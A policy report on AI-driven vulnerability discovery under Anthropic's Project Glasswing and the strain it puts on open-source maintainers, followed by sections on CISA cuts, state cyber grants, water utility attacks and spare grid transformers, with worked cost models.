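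VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings were real, but the figure covers only those that the security firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. An earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Somebody else had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

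Every false or exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer could spend writing patches. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received five findings from Mythos Preview that Anthropic had labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, only one proved to be a security flaw, and its severity was low. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen could not check those later figures, which rest on a social media post by Stenberg. One project is a small sample, and other maintainers have fixed critical flaws that Claude found.

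Evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's count suggests that the wider change is real. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. This is compatible with VulnCheck's 0.5% figure, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product need not credit Anthropic. Other AI models could also account for much of the increase.

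### Credits for finding, cash for fixing

At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running its models, and $4 million in cash for open-source security. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two security initiatives within the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*).

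The comparison overstates the imbalance a little, because maintainers can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good". But the credits don't replace the pay a volunteer would lose by taking a month off from a job to work on the software.

In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, also for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation to manage. Together with Anthropic's $4 million, that makes at most $16.5 million, since the two sums may overlap. Split evenly among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, it would be about $24,000 each. If a skilled engineer costs $250,000 a year, which is a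 guess, that would pay for five weeks of work.

Industry has spent much more on protecting its own customers. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, with $5 billion in backing according to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Four other coalitions had followed by July. One, Athena, is a group of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard. It removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It also plans to build hardened versions of the affected programs before the flaws become public. Companies that can use those versions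 will be protected earlier than everyone else, who must wait for the maintainers' release. The public also gains if the maintainers accept Athena's patches, but there seems to be no published figure for how many they have accepted.

Governments have mainly contributed coordination. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that is to receive reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and speed up the patches. It described the programme as "using the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which implies no new money. The government has cut back elsewhere. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In*, the standards agency NIST, which describes and grades publicly known flaws, has marked about 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled". This leaves users with more work to decide which flaws to fix first.

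Maintainers were short of money before Mythos. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from computer scientists that AI coding tools give maintainers more contributions to review while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. In October, after a large share of the world's websites went down, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argued for paying for the software that everyone depends on. PHP, the programming language at the centre of that episode, powers nearly 70% of websites.

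### Would more money have raised the patch rate?

Anthropic could presumably afford far more than six security firms, yet five sixths of its findings had not had an outside review by November. Qualified reviewers may be scarce, or Anthropic may have chosen not to spend more. Its response suggests that it didn't expect to solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. On 8 October it launched a free service that sends findings, without human review, to maintainers who ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human capacity to validate the findings remains the bottleneck. The service passes the work of validation to the maintainers, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service's information page, recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

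Quincy Castro, the head of security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with access to the most advanced models were finding flaws that they were "not equipped to fix". Banks have plenty of money, but they may lack people who know the code. Even if a bank's engineer writes a fix for an open-source program, a maintainer still has to review and include it.

Money can buy more of a volunteer's skilled time, though. Someone who maintains a library in the evenings could do it during the day if a grant replaced their salary, and would need no training. Suppose each patch takes three days of skilled work, from report to release. Anthropic's $4 million would pay for about 16 engineers for a year at $250,000 each, and they could finish some 1,200 patches, nearly twice as many as maintainers had released by November. A sum equal to the credits would pay for 400 engineers and 30,000 patches, but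 nobody could find 400 people who know the right programs at short notice. The first few million dollars would probably achieve much more than the last, because they could go to maintainers who already know the code.

Better reports also help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search in which every finding is checked and sent with proof. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported have been fixed. The average project received about eight reports in both cases, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the gap. But the projects and the flaws may differ in other ways, and the 80% is Cornelißen's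 own figure. Checking each finding also takes skilled work, but when a company's own staff do it, they save time for the few people who can approve a patch.

On this evidence, the immediate limit on patching is skilled people's time. Money can relieve part of that shortage, mostly over months rather than weeks. More credits for finding flaws would not have raised the patch rate, and may have lowered it by lengthening the queue. More cash for maintainers and reviewers probably would have raised it, though nobody seems to have tested this directly, for instance by comparing patch rates between projects that received grants and similar projects that didn't.

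### After the general release

The restriction on the most capable models lasted nine weeks. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A maintainer who had received a report of a flaw on the day Project Glasswing began would still have had almost four weeks left of the usual 90 days before disclosure.

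Anthropic replaced the limit on access to the model with limits on particular requests and users, so an ordinary customer could buy the model but might not get its full hacking ability. Security professionals could apply for looser safeguards, and in October the company merged that scheme and Project Glasswing into three levels of access, as Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Rivals had also caught up by then. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so shortly afterwards, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic had already acknowledged in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The restriction therefore delayed public access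 to the best tools for exploiting flaws more than it delayed the discovery of ordinary flaws.

The surge in reports began before the general release and continued after it. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. By August the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, were getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because its maintainers could no longer handle so many in private.

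There is little evidence so far that attackers have exploited the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of two cases. There may be so few because the restriction and the patches worked, or because most of the flaws were of little use to criminals, as VulnCheck suspects. The count leaves out attacks that nobody has detected and flaws that attackers found themselves.

Anthropic now worries that flaws do not stay secret for long. Its 90-day rule assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but the growing number of duplicates shows that others now do. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, therefore cuts the period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent from 1 January 2027. Maintainers of projects with serious flaws already past the old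 deadline get 30 more days before Anthropic publishes the details. VulnCheck had already counted ten findings past the deadline in June.

Anthropic promises to include a patch or another remedy with its reports where possible, to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch, and to negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. It also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude, which is again a credit rather than a salary. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch in May, which would fit within the new limit. But unless maintainers get more help, some flaws will become public before a patch exists, and the hospitals and water companies that run the software will have to protect themselves in other ways.

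## Public money for the cyber defence of hospitals, utilities and local government

A hospital that cannot wait for a patch can still separate its networks, keep offline backups and pay somebody to watch for intruders. But the money has to come out of its budget for patients, just as a water company or a town has to take it from the budget for pipes or schools. Most of these organisations probably spend too little on security, and would even if their managers fully understood the risk.

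### How much a hospital should spend

In 2002 the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much an organisation should spend to protect its information. In one version, a breach costs L dollars, and an organisation that spends z dollars on protection has a breach probability of v/(αz + 1). Here v is the probability with no spending, and α measures how quickly spending reduces it.

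The organisation wants to minimise the sum of its spending and expected loss, z + vL/(αz + 1). One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by vαL/(αz + 1)², and this saving shrinks as z grows. It should stop when the saving falls to one dollar, so the best spending is (√(vαL) − 1)/α.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that an unprotected hospital has a 30% chance of a breach each year (v = 0.3) and that α is 0.00001 per dollar, so the first $100,000 spent on security halves the risk. A breach costs the hospital $10 million, and the total cost to everyone, including the hospital, patients and neighbouring emergency departments, is $50 million.

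| | The hospital counts only its own loss | The hospital counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best yearly spending | $448,000 | $1.12 million |
| Chance of a breach | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Expected loss to everyone | $2.74 million | $1.22 million |
| Spending plus expected loss to everyone | $3.19 million | $2.35 million |

Moving from the first column to the second costs $677,000 and prevents about $1.5 million of expected loss. The hospital gets only $303,000 of that benefit, so its board has a good financial reason to refuse. The board would choose the higher spending if somebody else paid 80 cents of each extra dollar, because 80% of the loss falls on other people.

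Small organisations may have no reason to spend anything on security. With the same v and α, a water company that would lose less than about $333,000 in a breach does best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Its customers could still lose far more if the water supply failed.

The effect of a fixed grant also depends on how much the recipient already spends on cyber security. A grant of $300,000 might add nothing to the protection of a hospital that already spends $448,000, because the board could withdraw $300,000 of its own money. A town that spends nothing would put the whole grant into new protection.

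The model has serious limits. Nobody knows v or α for a real hospital, and the loss to everyone is even harder to estimate. Security also can't be bought one dollar at a time, since a town without technical staff gains little from a firewall it can't run. The model assumes that the hospital has the cash and that the attacker does not react to the defences, whereas in Varian's model the attacker does. But whatever the exact numbers, the gap between the two columns appears whenever other people bear part of the loss and more spending would still reduce the risk.

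Cheaper attacks would widen the gap between the amount of spending that is best for a hospital itself and the amount that is best for everyone. If AI doubled the risk to an unprotected hospital, to 60%, the first would rise to about $675,000 and the second to about $1.63 million.

### Fewer people at the federal cyber agency

Free government help is one way to close the gap. In the United States, much of it comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA protects federal networks, but it also advises utilities and local governments and tests their defences.

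By July 2025 a third of CISA's workforce had left through buyouts, early retirement or layoffs, according to Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0*. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, puts the number at around 1,000. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was preparing in September to hire roughly 250 people. That would replace about a quarter of those who left.

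The White House also asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's $3.01 billion budget for fiscal year 2026. House appropriators proposed a cut of $135 million instead. The administration had already moved unspent CISA money from the earlier budget to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which is in the same department. One senator put the amount at nearly $144 million, Axios reported.

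### One proposed cut, several figures

In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed a further cut to CISA's budget for 2027. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) gives two figures for the cut, $707 million and $361 million, both from government documents, while Cybersecurity Dive gives $386 million, from the agency's detailed request.

The two figures probably differ mostly because they use different baselines. When officials wrote the budget, Congress had not passed a full 2026 budget for the Department of Homeland Security, so the budget summary compared the request with the last stopgap law, extended to a full year, to get $707 million. CyberScoop suggests that the smaller figure uses another baseline, but the department did not answer its question. If both documents subtract the same request, their baselines differ by about $346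 million. The larger figure would then measure the cut from the agency's old level of funding, and the smaller one the cut beyond reductions already expected. Totals in press reports don't settle the matter. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) gives a fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, a cut of only about $500 million.

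The request would remove 867 of the agency's posts and leave 2,865, but 301 of those removed were already vacant. If 1,000 departures were a third of the workforce, about 2,000 people remained, so the agency would have more posts than staff even after the cut. Clark and Mannix (2026) warn in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the budget could require 900 more layoffs, but that figure is therefore probably too high. People in the programmes that would close could still lose their jobs while other posts stayed empty.

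Much of the saving would come from help for outsiders. Cybersecurity Dive lists these changes among others:

- CISA would lose 71 field advisers, who help local governments and utilities harden their defences.
- It would run about 240 fewer tests in which its staff try to break into an infrastructure operator's systems, a reduction of about 60% that saves $19.3 million.
- It would stop spending $45 million on training for its partners and point them to free resources.
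- It would cut by 75% a programme that runs intrusion sensors on the networks of infrastructure operators.
- It would spend $66 million more on a programme that protects federal networks.

The cancelled tests cost around $80,000 each, which a small water company could hardly afford. A government that makes these changes acts like the hospital board in the model. It keeps protecting the networks whose failure would hurt it directly and spends less on protection that mostly benefits others.

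### The case for the cuts and the case against

The administration says it wants to return CISA to its core mission and end "weaponization and waste". Its officials argue that states should run election security and that the agency's work on misinformation risked overreach. They also expect automation and simpler contracts to do some of the work more cheaply. Parts of this case are sound. The request would cut 223 posts from a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority to inspect has lapsed. It would also give the states 53 new coordinators.

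The arguments about elections and misinformation apply to very little of the proposed cut. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations in 2023. That is less than 1% of the cut, even by the smallest estimate. The election security team has 14 people. CyberScoop also notes that the 2027 summary repeats the wording of the 2026 one and promises to end programmes that the agency had already closed.

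The budget summary defines the core mission as defending federal networks and improving the security of critical infrastructure. Fewer advisers and tests for water companies are hard to reconcile with the goal of improving infrastructure security. John Bambenek, a security consultant, told SiliconANGLE that the White House appears to want states, local governments and private industry "to fend for themselves".

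Andrew Grotto, a White House cyber official under Presidents Obama and Trump, told Axios in 2025 that states would need more money to replace the lost help and that AI tools would take years to replace it. Models have improved a great deal since, so his timeline for AI may prove too pessimistic, but a rural water company may have nobody who can fix the flaws that models find.

Congress has not yet decided on the 2027 cut. The Department of Homeland Security is operating on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Congress could pass another stopgap or a full budget before then, but the dispute over ICE makes both harder, because the same bill usually funds ICE and CISA.

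### Grants for states and towns

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program gave states $1 billion over four years, according to White in *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*. States had to direct 80% of the money to services for local government.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025 (Quinlan, 2026, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities*). The House had advanced the bipartisan PILLAR Act to renew it until 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, which they described as roughly the old average. Some money from earlier rounds was still reaching towns in 2026, which may be why New York's security director, Colin Ahern, still spoke of the programme's "imminent expiration"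 in May.

The grants were never large enough to close the gap in the model. A separate federally supported centre that shares warnings and provides free monitoring served about 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators before the government withdrew part of its funding. If the local share of a $300 million grant were split equally among that many, each would get about $13,000 a year, so states got more from the money by buying protection in bulk.

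Three states described their results to a House subcommittee on 21 May. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, reported that the state had received about $21 million and secured 89,684 computers and other devices. That is at most $234 per device, because the money also paid for training, firewalls and recovery systems. Some towns had no monitoring of their computers when they joined, as the model would predict for organisations with little of their own to lose. Darby thought Tennessee could have used several times as much money.

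Tennessee's best evidence of improvement is a 19.2% rise in security scores among 208 organisations that took part in a national review three years in a row. But the organisations scored themselves, and those that kept taking part were probably among the keenest. There is also no comparison with similar towns that got no help.

Ransomware incidents that New York's local governments reported to the state fell from 14 in 2023 to none in the first four months of 2026, while reports of other incidents rose. At the 2023 rate, there would have been four or five in four months, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Ahern credits the state's shared services, especially monitoring software on more than 100,000 local devices. Staff in one county with the software contained an intrusion in 37 minutes, while a similar intrusion in a county without it took two days to contain. A single pair of cases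 could be misleading, and police action against ransomware gangs may also have contributed to the fall. Ahern presents the monitoring as a state investment, whereas the federal grants paid for more than 112,000 login devices for multi-factor authentication, so the fall in ransomware doesn't show what the grants achieved.

Florida shows how far a state can replace federal money. It put $30 million, $40 million and $15 million into its own programme in the past three funding rounds, about four times what Tennessee received from Washington. The state buys the tools and gives them to local governments. About 90% of the latest applicants agreed to share their security data with the state, so it can warn other counties when one is attacked. This supports the administration's view that states can do more. But the latest round was the smallest of the three, and a poorer state may not be able to afford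 such a programme.

Republicans on the committee did not simply oppose renewal. White quotes Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, who noted that the programme had four years of history and asked "whether the outcomes match the investment". That is a fair question, but it has become harder to answer because, as Ahern told the subcommittee, the national review behind Tennessee's scores had been discontinued. Towns also used that review to qualify for the grants.

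At the hearing, Darby warned that the time between the restricted release of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview and its general availability was shrinking, which left software vendors little time to develop and distribute patches. She asked for an emergency fund that could approve requests in days instead of months. Ahern, an official who runs defences, asked for early access to the most advanced models to be extended to state defenders, beyond the organisations in schemes such as Project Glasswing. He also wanted federal rules that would require developers to test their models' hacking abilities before release and to report attacks on critical infrastructure. He was therefore asking for tighter control of AI models as well as help for defenders.

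### Hospitals fall between the programmes

The federal programmes described here include no equivalent grants for hospitals. The state and local money goes mainly to services for local government, so it can help a county hospital, but most American hospitals are privately run. The warning centre also served public hospitals, which lose support when its funding shrinks.

A government could reach private hospitals through Medicare, because most hospitals depend on its payments. It could require basic protections such as offline backups as a condition of payment, much as it now requires researchers with federal grants to buy screened DNA. This would add little to the government's budget because hospitals would pay for the protections, and the poorest might have to take the money from patient care. If the invented figures in the model were right, a rule that pushed a hospital to the level of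 protection that is best for everyone would cost it $677,000 a year and return $303,000. The hospital would need a subsidy of $374,000 a year to break even.

### Water companies: rules or resources

Hackers began a coordinated series of attacks on American water systems in late July 2026 and had hit at least 30 systems in 12 states by 10 August, according to *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). In Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people, they shut down the controls of the treatment plant and the well. Officials asked residents to save water until the system was working again some hours later. Willson found no reports of major harm to drinking water. Some experts suspect Iranian involvement. Willson does not say that the attackers used AI.

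The attacks did not need AI. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the hackers had exploited the lack of basic controls that experts had recommended for decades. Because the fixes were simple, this points to a shortage of staff and attention as much as of money. Most of the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater providers are small and rarely have anyone with the necessary expertise. A grant of $10,000 a year would not pay for even one technician, yet giving that much to every provider would cost $1.5 billion, five times what the coalition had asked for in state and local grants. Shared staff, such as the field advisers whom the 2027 budget would cut, are a cheaper way to spread scarce skills.

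For almost two decades, attempts to set compulsory minimum standards have failed because lawmakers have been reluctant to burden the smallest utilities. The Biden administration tried to have the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) check utilities' cybersecurity, but Republican states and industry groups defeated the plan. On 10 August the Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would let the EPA require utilities to fix the weaknesses it finds and would make assessments compulsory for large utilities.

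Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee on the environment, called the attacks frightening but said that the answer was more resources. The two positions are largely compatible. In the model, a utility with little of its own to lose will not spend enough unless a rule compels it, and if the rule comes without money, customers pay for the protection through their bills. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, an October 2026 opinion piece by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for smaller ones, with federal support for both. That division makes sense because a large utility can comply with a rule, while a small one may not know where to start.

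### New money since AI made hacking easier

The clearest new commitments that respond to AI-enabled hacking, including Britain's National Cyber Shield and OpenAI's subsidised tools for defenders of essential services, have come from outside the American federal budget. Teale's *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (2026) reports that US federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding within weeks of the water attacks. Utilities had been under attack for years before that. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) counts dozens that had to take systems offline, run them by hand or suspend services such as billing.

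CISA's workload has grown faster than its staff. In June 2026, PYMNTS reported that new AI-related duties had pushed the depleted agency towards "ruthless" prioritisation (*CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push*).

The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Thompson, who is likely to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, told Starks that he would extend the state and local grants, speed up hiring at CISA and improve support for water companies. Maggie Hassan, in line to lead the corresponding Senate committee, wants to reverse the agency's cuts. President Trump could veto their bills. The history of FEMA's BRIC grants suggests that Congress appropriating money may not be enough, because the administration would still have to hire the staff and release the funds.

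## Spare transformers for the electricity grid

If a regulator sets an electricity company's prices, the company can recover approved spending on protection from its customers' bills. Hospitals and towns can't do this, and disaster preparedness grants depend on Congress and FEMA. Some of the company's spending goes on spare capacity that sits idle until something breaks, such as extra transformers, which are expensive. A spare transformer can't prevent an attack, but it can shorten a blackout, whether the cause was a hacker using an AI model, a storm or the failure of an old transformer.

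### What a large transformer does

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Power stations generate at up to 34,500 volts, and much of the power would turn to heat in the wires if it travelled hundreds of miles at that voltage. A transformer at the power station therefore raises the voltage, often to several hundred thousand volts, and others near customers lower it again. A large power transformer handles at least 100 megavolt-amperes, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes.

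Manufacturers usually design each large transformer to order. The Government Accountability Office's *Electricity Grid* (2023) puts the price at up to $10 million. One utility paid more than $400,000 to move a unit about 275 miles, and the United States had ten of the special rail cars that carry the largest units. The country imported over 80% of the large transformers it used in 2019, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores.

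Grid operators plan for the loss of a single large transformer and can usually send power round it. Losing several at once is much more serious, because the remaining equipment may be unable to carry the load and a blackout can spread to other regions. *Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2016), a study by the consultancy ICF for the Department of Energy, cites press accounts of a federal analysis in which such a blackout could last 18 months or more, but notes that experts disagree about this. After an attack in California in 2013, the utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout, though repairs took nearly a month and cost more than $15 million.

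Manufacturers would presumably prioritise emergency orders, and some utilities can borrow a transformer from a less important substation. Ordinary delivery times therefore probably overstate how long people would be without power, but they show how long a utility would have to manage without a spare after using its last one.

### Prices, delivery times and data centres

One large utility told GAO that it used to wait 12 to 18 months for a large transformer, but by 2023 was waiting 18 to 36 months. A survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). More recently, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*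 (2026) reported in November that an order can take more than three years.

Prices for power transformers have risen by 77% since 2019, according to 中财网's *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026). Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the real increase is about 40%. But Jereza (2026), writing for the Department of Energy in *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, says some transformers now cost four to nine times what they did five years ago. She is probably referring to smaller models. A utility told GAO that the price of one such model rose from about $5,700 in 2020 to at least $22,000 in early 2023.

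Demand has grown much faster than factories can expand. Orders for substation transformers rose by 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for power station units rose by 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited in Dunlop's *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (2026). New power plants, the replacement of old equipment and the electrification of industry all contributed to this growth. Data centres may matter more in future. A Johns Hopkins University study published in November 2026 found that they could account for up to two thirds of the gap between supply and demand, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026). The study forecasts acute shortages by 2030. Its lead author, Yury Dvorkin, explains in Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026) that utilities have to outbid data centre developers,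 who can pay extra for speed. Building data centres for AI is therefore making spare transformers, a defence against AI-enabled attacks, more expensive.

Utilities also need more spares when replacements take longer to arrive. Suppose a group of utilities loses one large transformer a year on average, at random times, and orders a replacement each time. If m is the average number of failures during one delivery period, the chance that s spares are enough is the sum of e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k! for k from 0 to s.

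| | One-year wait | Two-and-a-half-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures during the wait (m) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance that three spares are enough | 98% | 76% |
| Spares needed for at least a 98% chance | 3 | 6 |
| Cost of those spares, at $5 million each before the 77% price rise and $8.85 million after it | $15 million | $53 million |

In this example, the same protection costs three and a half times as much as before the shortage. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but a coordinated attack could disable ten transformers in a night, more than six spares could replace.

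### The federal reserve

In 2015 Congress told the Department of Energy to produce a plan for a strategic reserve of large transformers. The department's March 2017 report recommended relying on voluntary industry schemes and existing reliability standards. The government has not built a reserve.

Industry officials gave GAO several reasons for not wanting a federal transformer reserve. Utilities use so many different designs that a reserve would need many types of transformer. Somebody would have to decide which utilities got the spares when several needed them. Federal purchases would also compete with utilities for scarce factory capacity, lengthening the wait for everybody. This last objection is strong today but was weaker in 2017, before the long delays began. A reserve would have been cheaper and quicker to fill then. Some smaller utilities suggested a federal stock of mobile substations,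 which fit on trailers and could keep power flowing until a permanent replacement arrived.

*Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the president, proposed a "virtual reserve". According to Utility Dive, the government would act as buyer of last resort if orders to American manufacturers fell below a set level. Manufacturers have reason to want this guarantee, since American plants used only about 40% of their capacity for large transformers in 2010. It could eventually shorten the wait for all buyers, but the government would not stockpile any transformers, so the reserve would provide no spares on the day of an attack.

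Federal action since 2025 has also focused mainly on manufacturing. In August 2026 Jereza announced plans for a programme worth up to $375 million to strengthen the domestic supply chain, including by refurbishing more old equipment and making designs more standard. The department expects the programme to cut delivery times by up to 10%. A full 10% cut would reduce the average from 128 weeks to about 115.

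The Energy Bills Relief Act, a 2026 House bill, would create a $2.1 billion Strategic Transformer Resilience Program, according to PolicyRisk's summary. At $10 million each, that would buy 210 large transformers, not counting the cost of moving, storing and guarding them. The number would probably be lower because the money would come through the Defense Production Act, which the government often uses to expand factories. The House has passed a more modest bill, the Electric Supply Chain Act, in December 2025, according to BillSponsor's *House Bill 3638*. It would require the Department of Energy to assess the supply chain and report to Congress. Both bills will lapse in January unless they become law.

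GAO asked the department in 2023 for two plans with timetables, one for fixing the supply chain and one for helping small utilities share equipment. GAO reports that both recommendations were still open in May 2026, although the department had started work on common designs and on a website to help utilities find compatible parts.

### Sharing schemes and Grid Assurance

Utilities have set up their own arrangements instead. GAO describes four, whose membership figures date from October 2022 to March 2023.

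| Scheme | What it offers | When it applies | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Each member keeps a set number of spares and must sell to a member that needs one | Terrorism, together with a presidential declaration of an emergency | 57 owners |
| SpareConnect | Contacts at other utilities that may have equipment to sell | Any emergency or unusual failure | 120 owners |
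| RESTORE | Help in finding replacement equipment | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts supply or threatens the grid's stability | 18 companies |
| Grid Assurance | Equipment that the company owns and stores in secure warehouses | An event that the subscriber declares, such as an attack, solar storm or earthquake | 31 companies |

STEP places the firmest obligation on its members to share spares, but it applies in the fewest situations and doesn't cover hurricanes. SpareConnect covers almost any failure but doesn't require members to hold or sell spares. Grid Assurance avoids both problems by buying spares in advance and charging subscribers a fee. Eight energy companies announced it in 2015, and six utility groups then became its equal owners.

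Most members of these schemes are large utilities with shareholders. None of the rural cooperatives or city-owned utilities that GAO interviewed belonged to one. Some thought that joining would cost too much or take too much staff time, and others had never heard of the schemes. GAO spoke to only ten utilities in detail, so the share of small utilities that belong is uncertain. Even a small utility may own a substation whose failure would affect a wide area.

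### Who pays for idle equipment

A regulator normally lets a utility charge enough to cover its running costs, the depreciation of its equipment, and a return on the money it has invested. Suppose a utility buys a spare transformer for $10 million, spreads the cost over 40 years, and may earn 7% a year on the part customers have not yet repaid. In the first year, customers pay $250,000 towards the purchase and $700,000 as the return, a total of $950,000. That is 95 cents each if the utility has a million customers but $47.50 each if it has 20,000, which helps explain why small utilities seldom keep spares of this size.

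The electricity customers who pay for a spare transformer are largely the same people it protects from blackouts. It also benefits some people who paid nothing for it, because a blackout can spread to other regions.

A regulator has to agree that the cost of a spare transformer is reasonable before a utility can recover it, and an idle transformer is harder to justify than one in daily use. A company that earns a return on whatever it buys may also want to buy too much, so regulators have good reason to be sceptical. Some utilities told GAO they feared they could not recover the cost of a spare. Officials at some larger utilities said regulators had approved the cost of some of their spares but not all.

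Federal decisions have removed part of this uncertainty. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets rates for sending power between states, assured members of STEP that they could recover the cost of spares they bought, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEMA Applauds FERC Ruling On Spare Transformers*. In March 2016 it ruled that subscribing to Grid Assurance was prudent and that subscribers, who would still have to file to recover the fee, could do so without reopening all their other rates, according to slides from Grid Assurance. A subscription can also form part of the security plan that a binding federal standard requires for certain critical sites, which gives a utility another argument to make to its regulator. But state commissions set most of the prices that households pay, and FERC's rulings do not determine what those commissions will allow.

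### Winter preparation in Texas

Texas shows what can happen when no approved tariff or binding standard supports spending on redundancy. Insulation and heaters at a power station are a kind of redundancy, because they aren't needed on most days. Regulators set the charges for power lines in Texas, but most of its power stations compete on a wholesale market and have no guaranteed way to recover what they spend preparing for a rare freeze. After a freeze in February 2011 led to rolling blackouts, federal investigators recommended better winter preparation, but the state did not make it compulsory.

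In February 2021 a longer freeze disabled so many power stations that the grid operator ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to prevent a total collapse. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. A joint federal and industry inquiry found that frozen equipment was the most common cause of the power station failures, followed by fuel supply problems.

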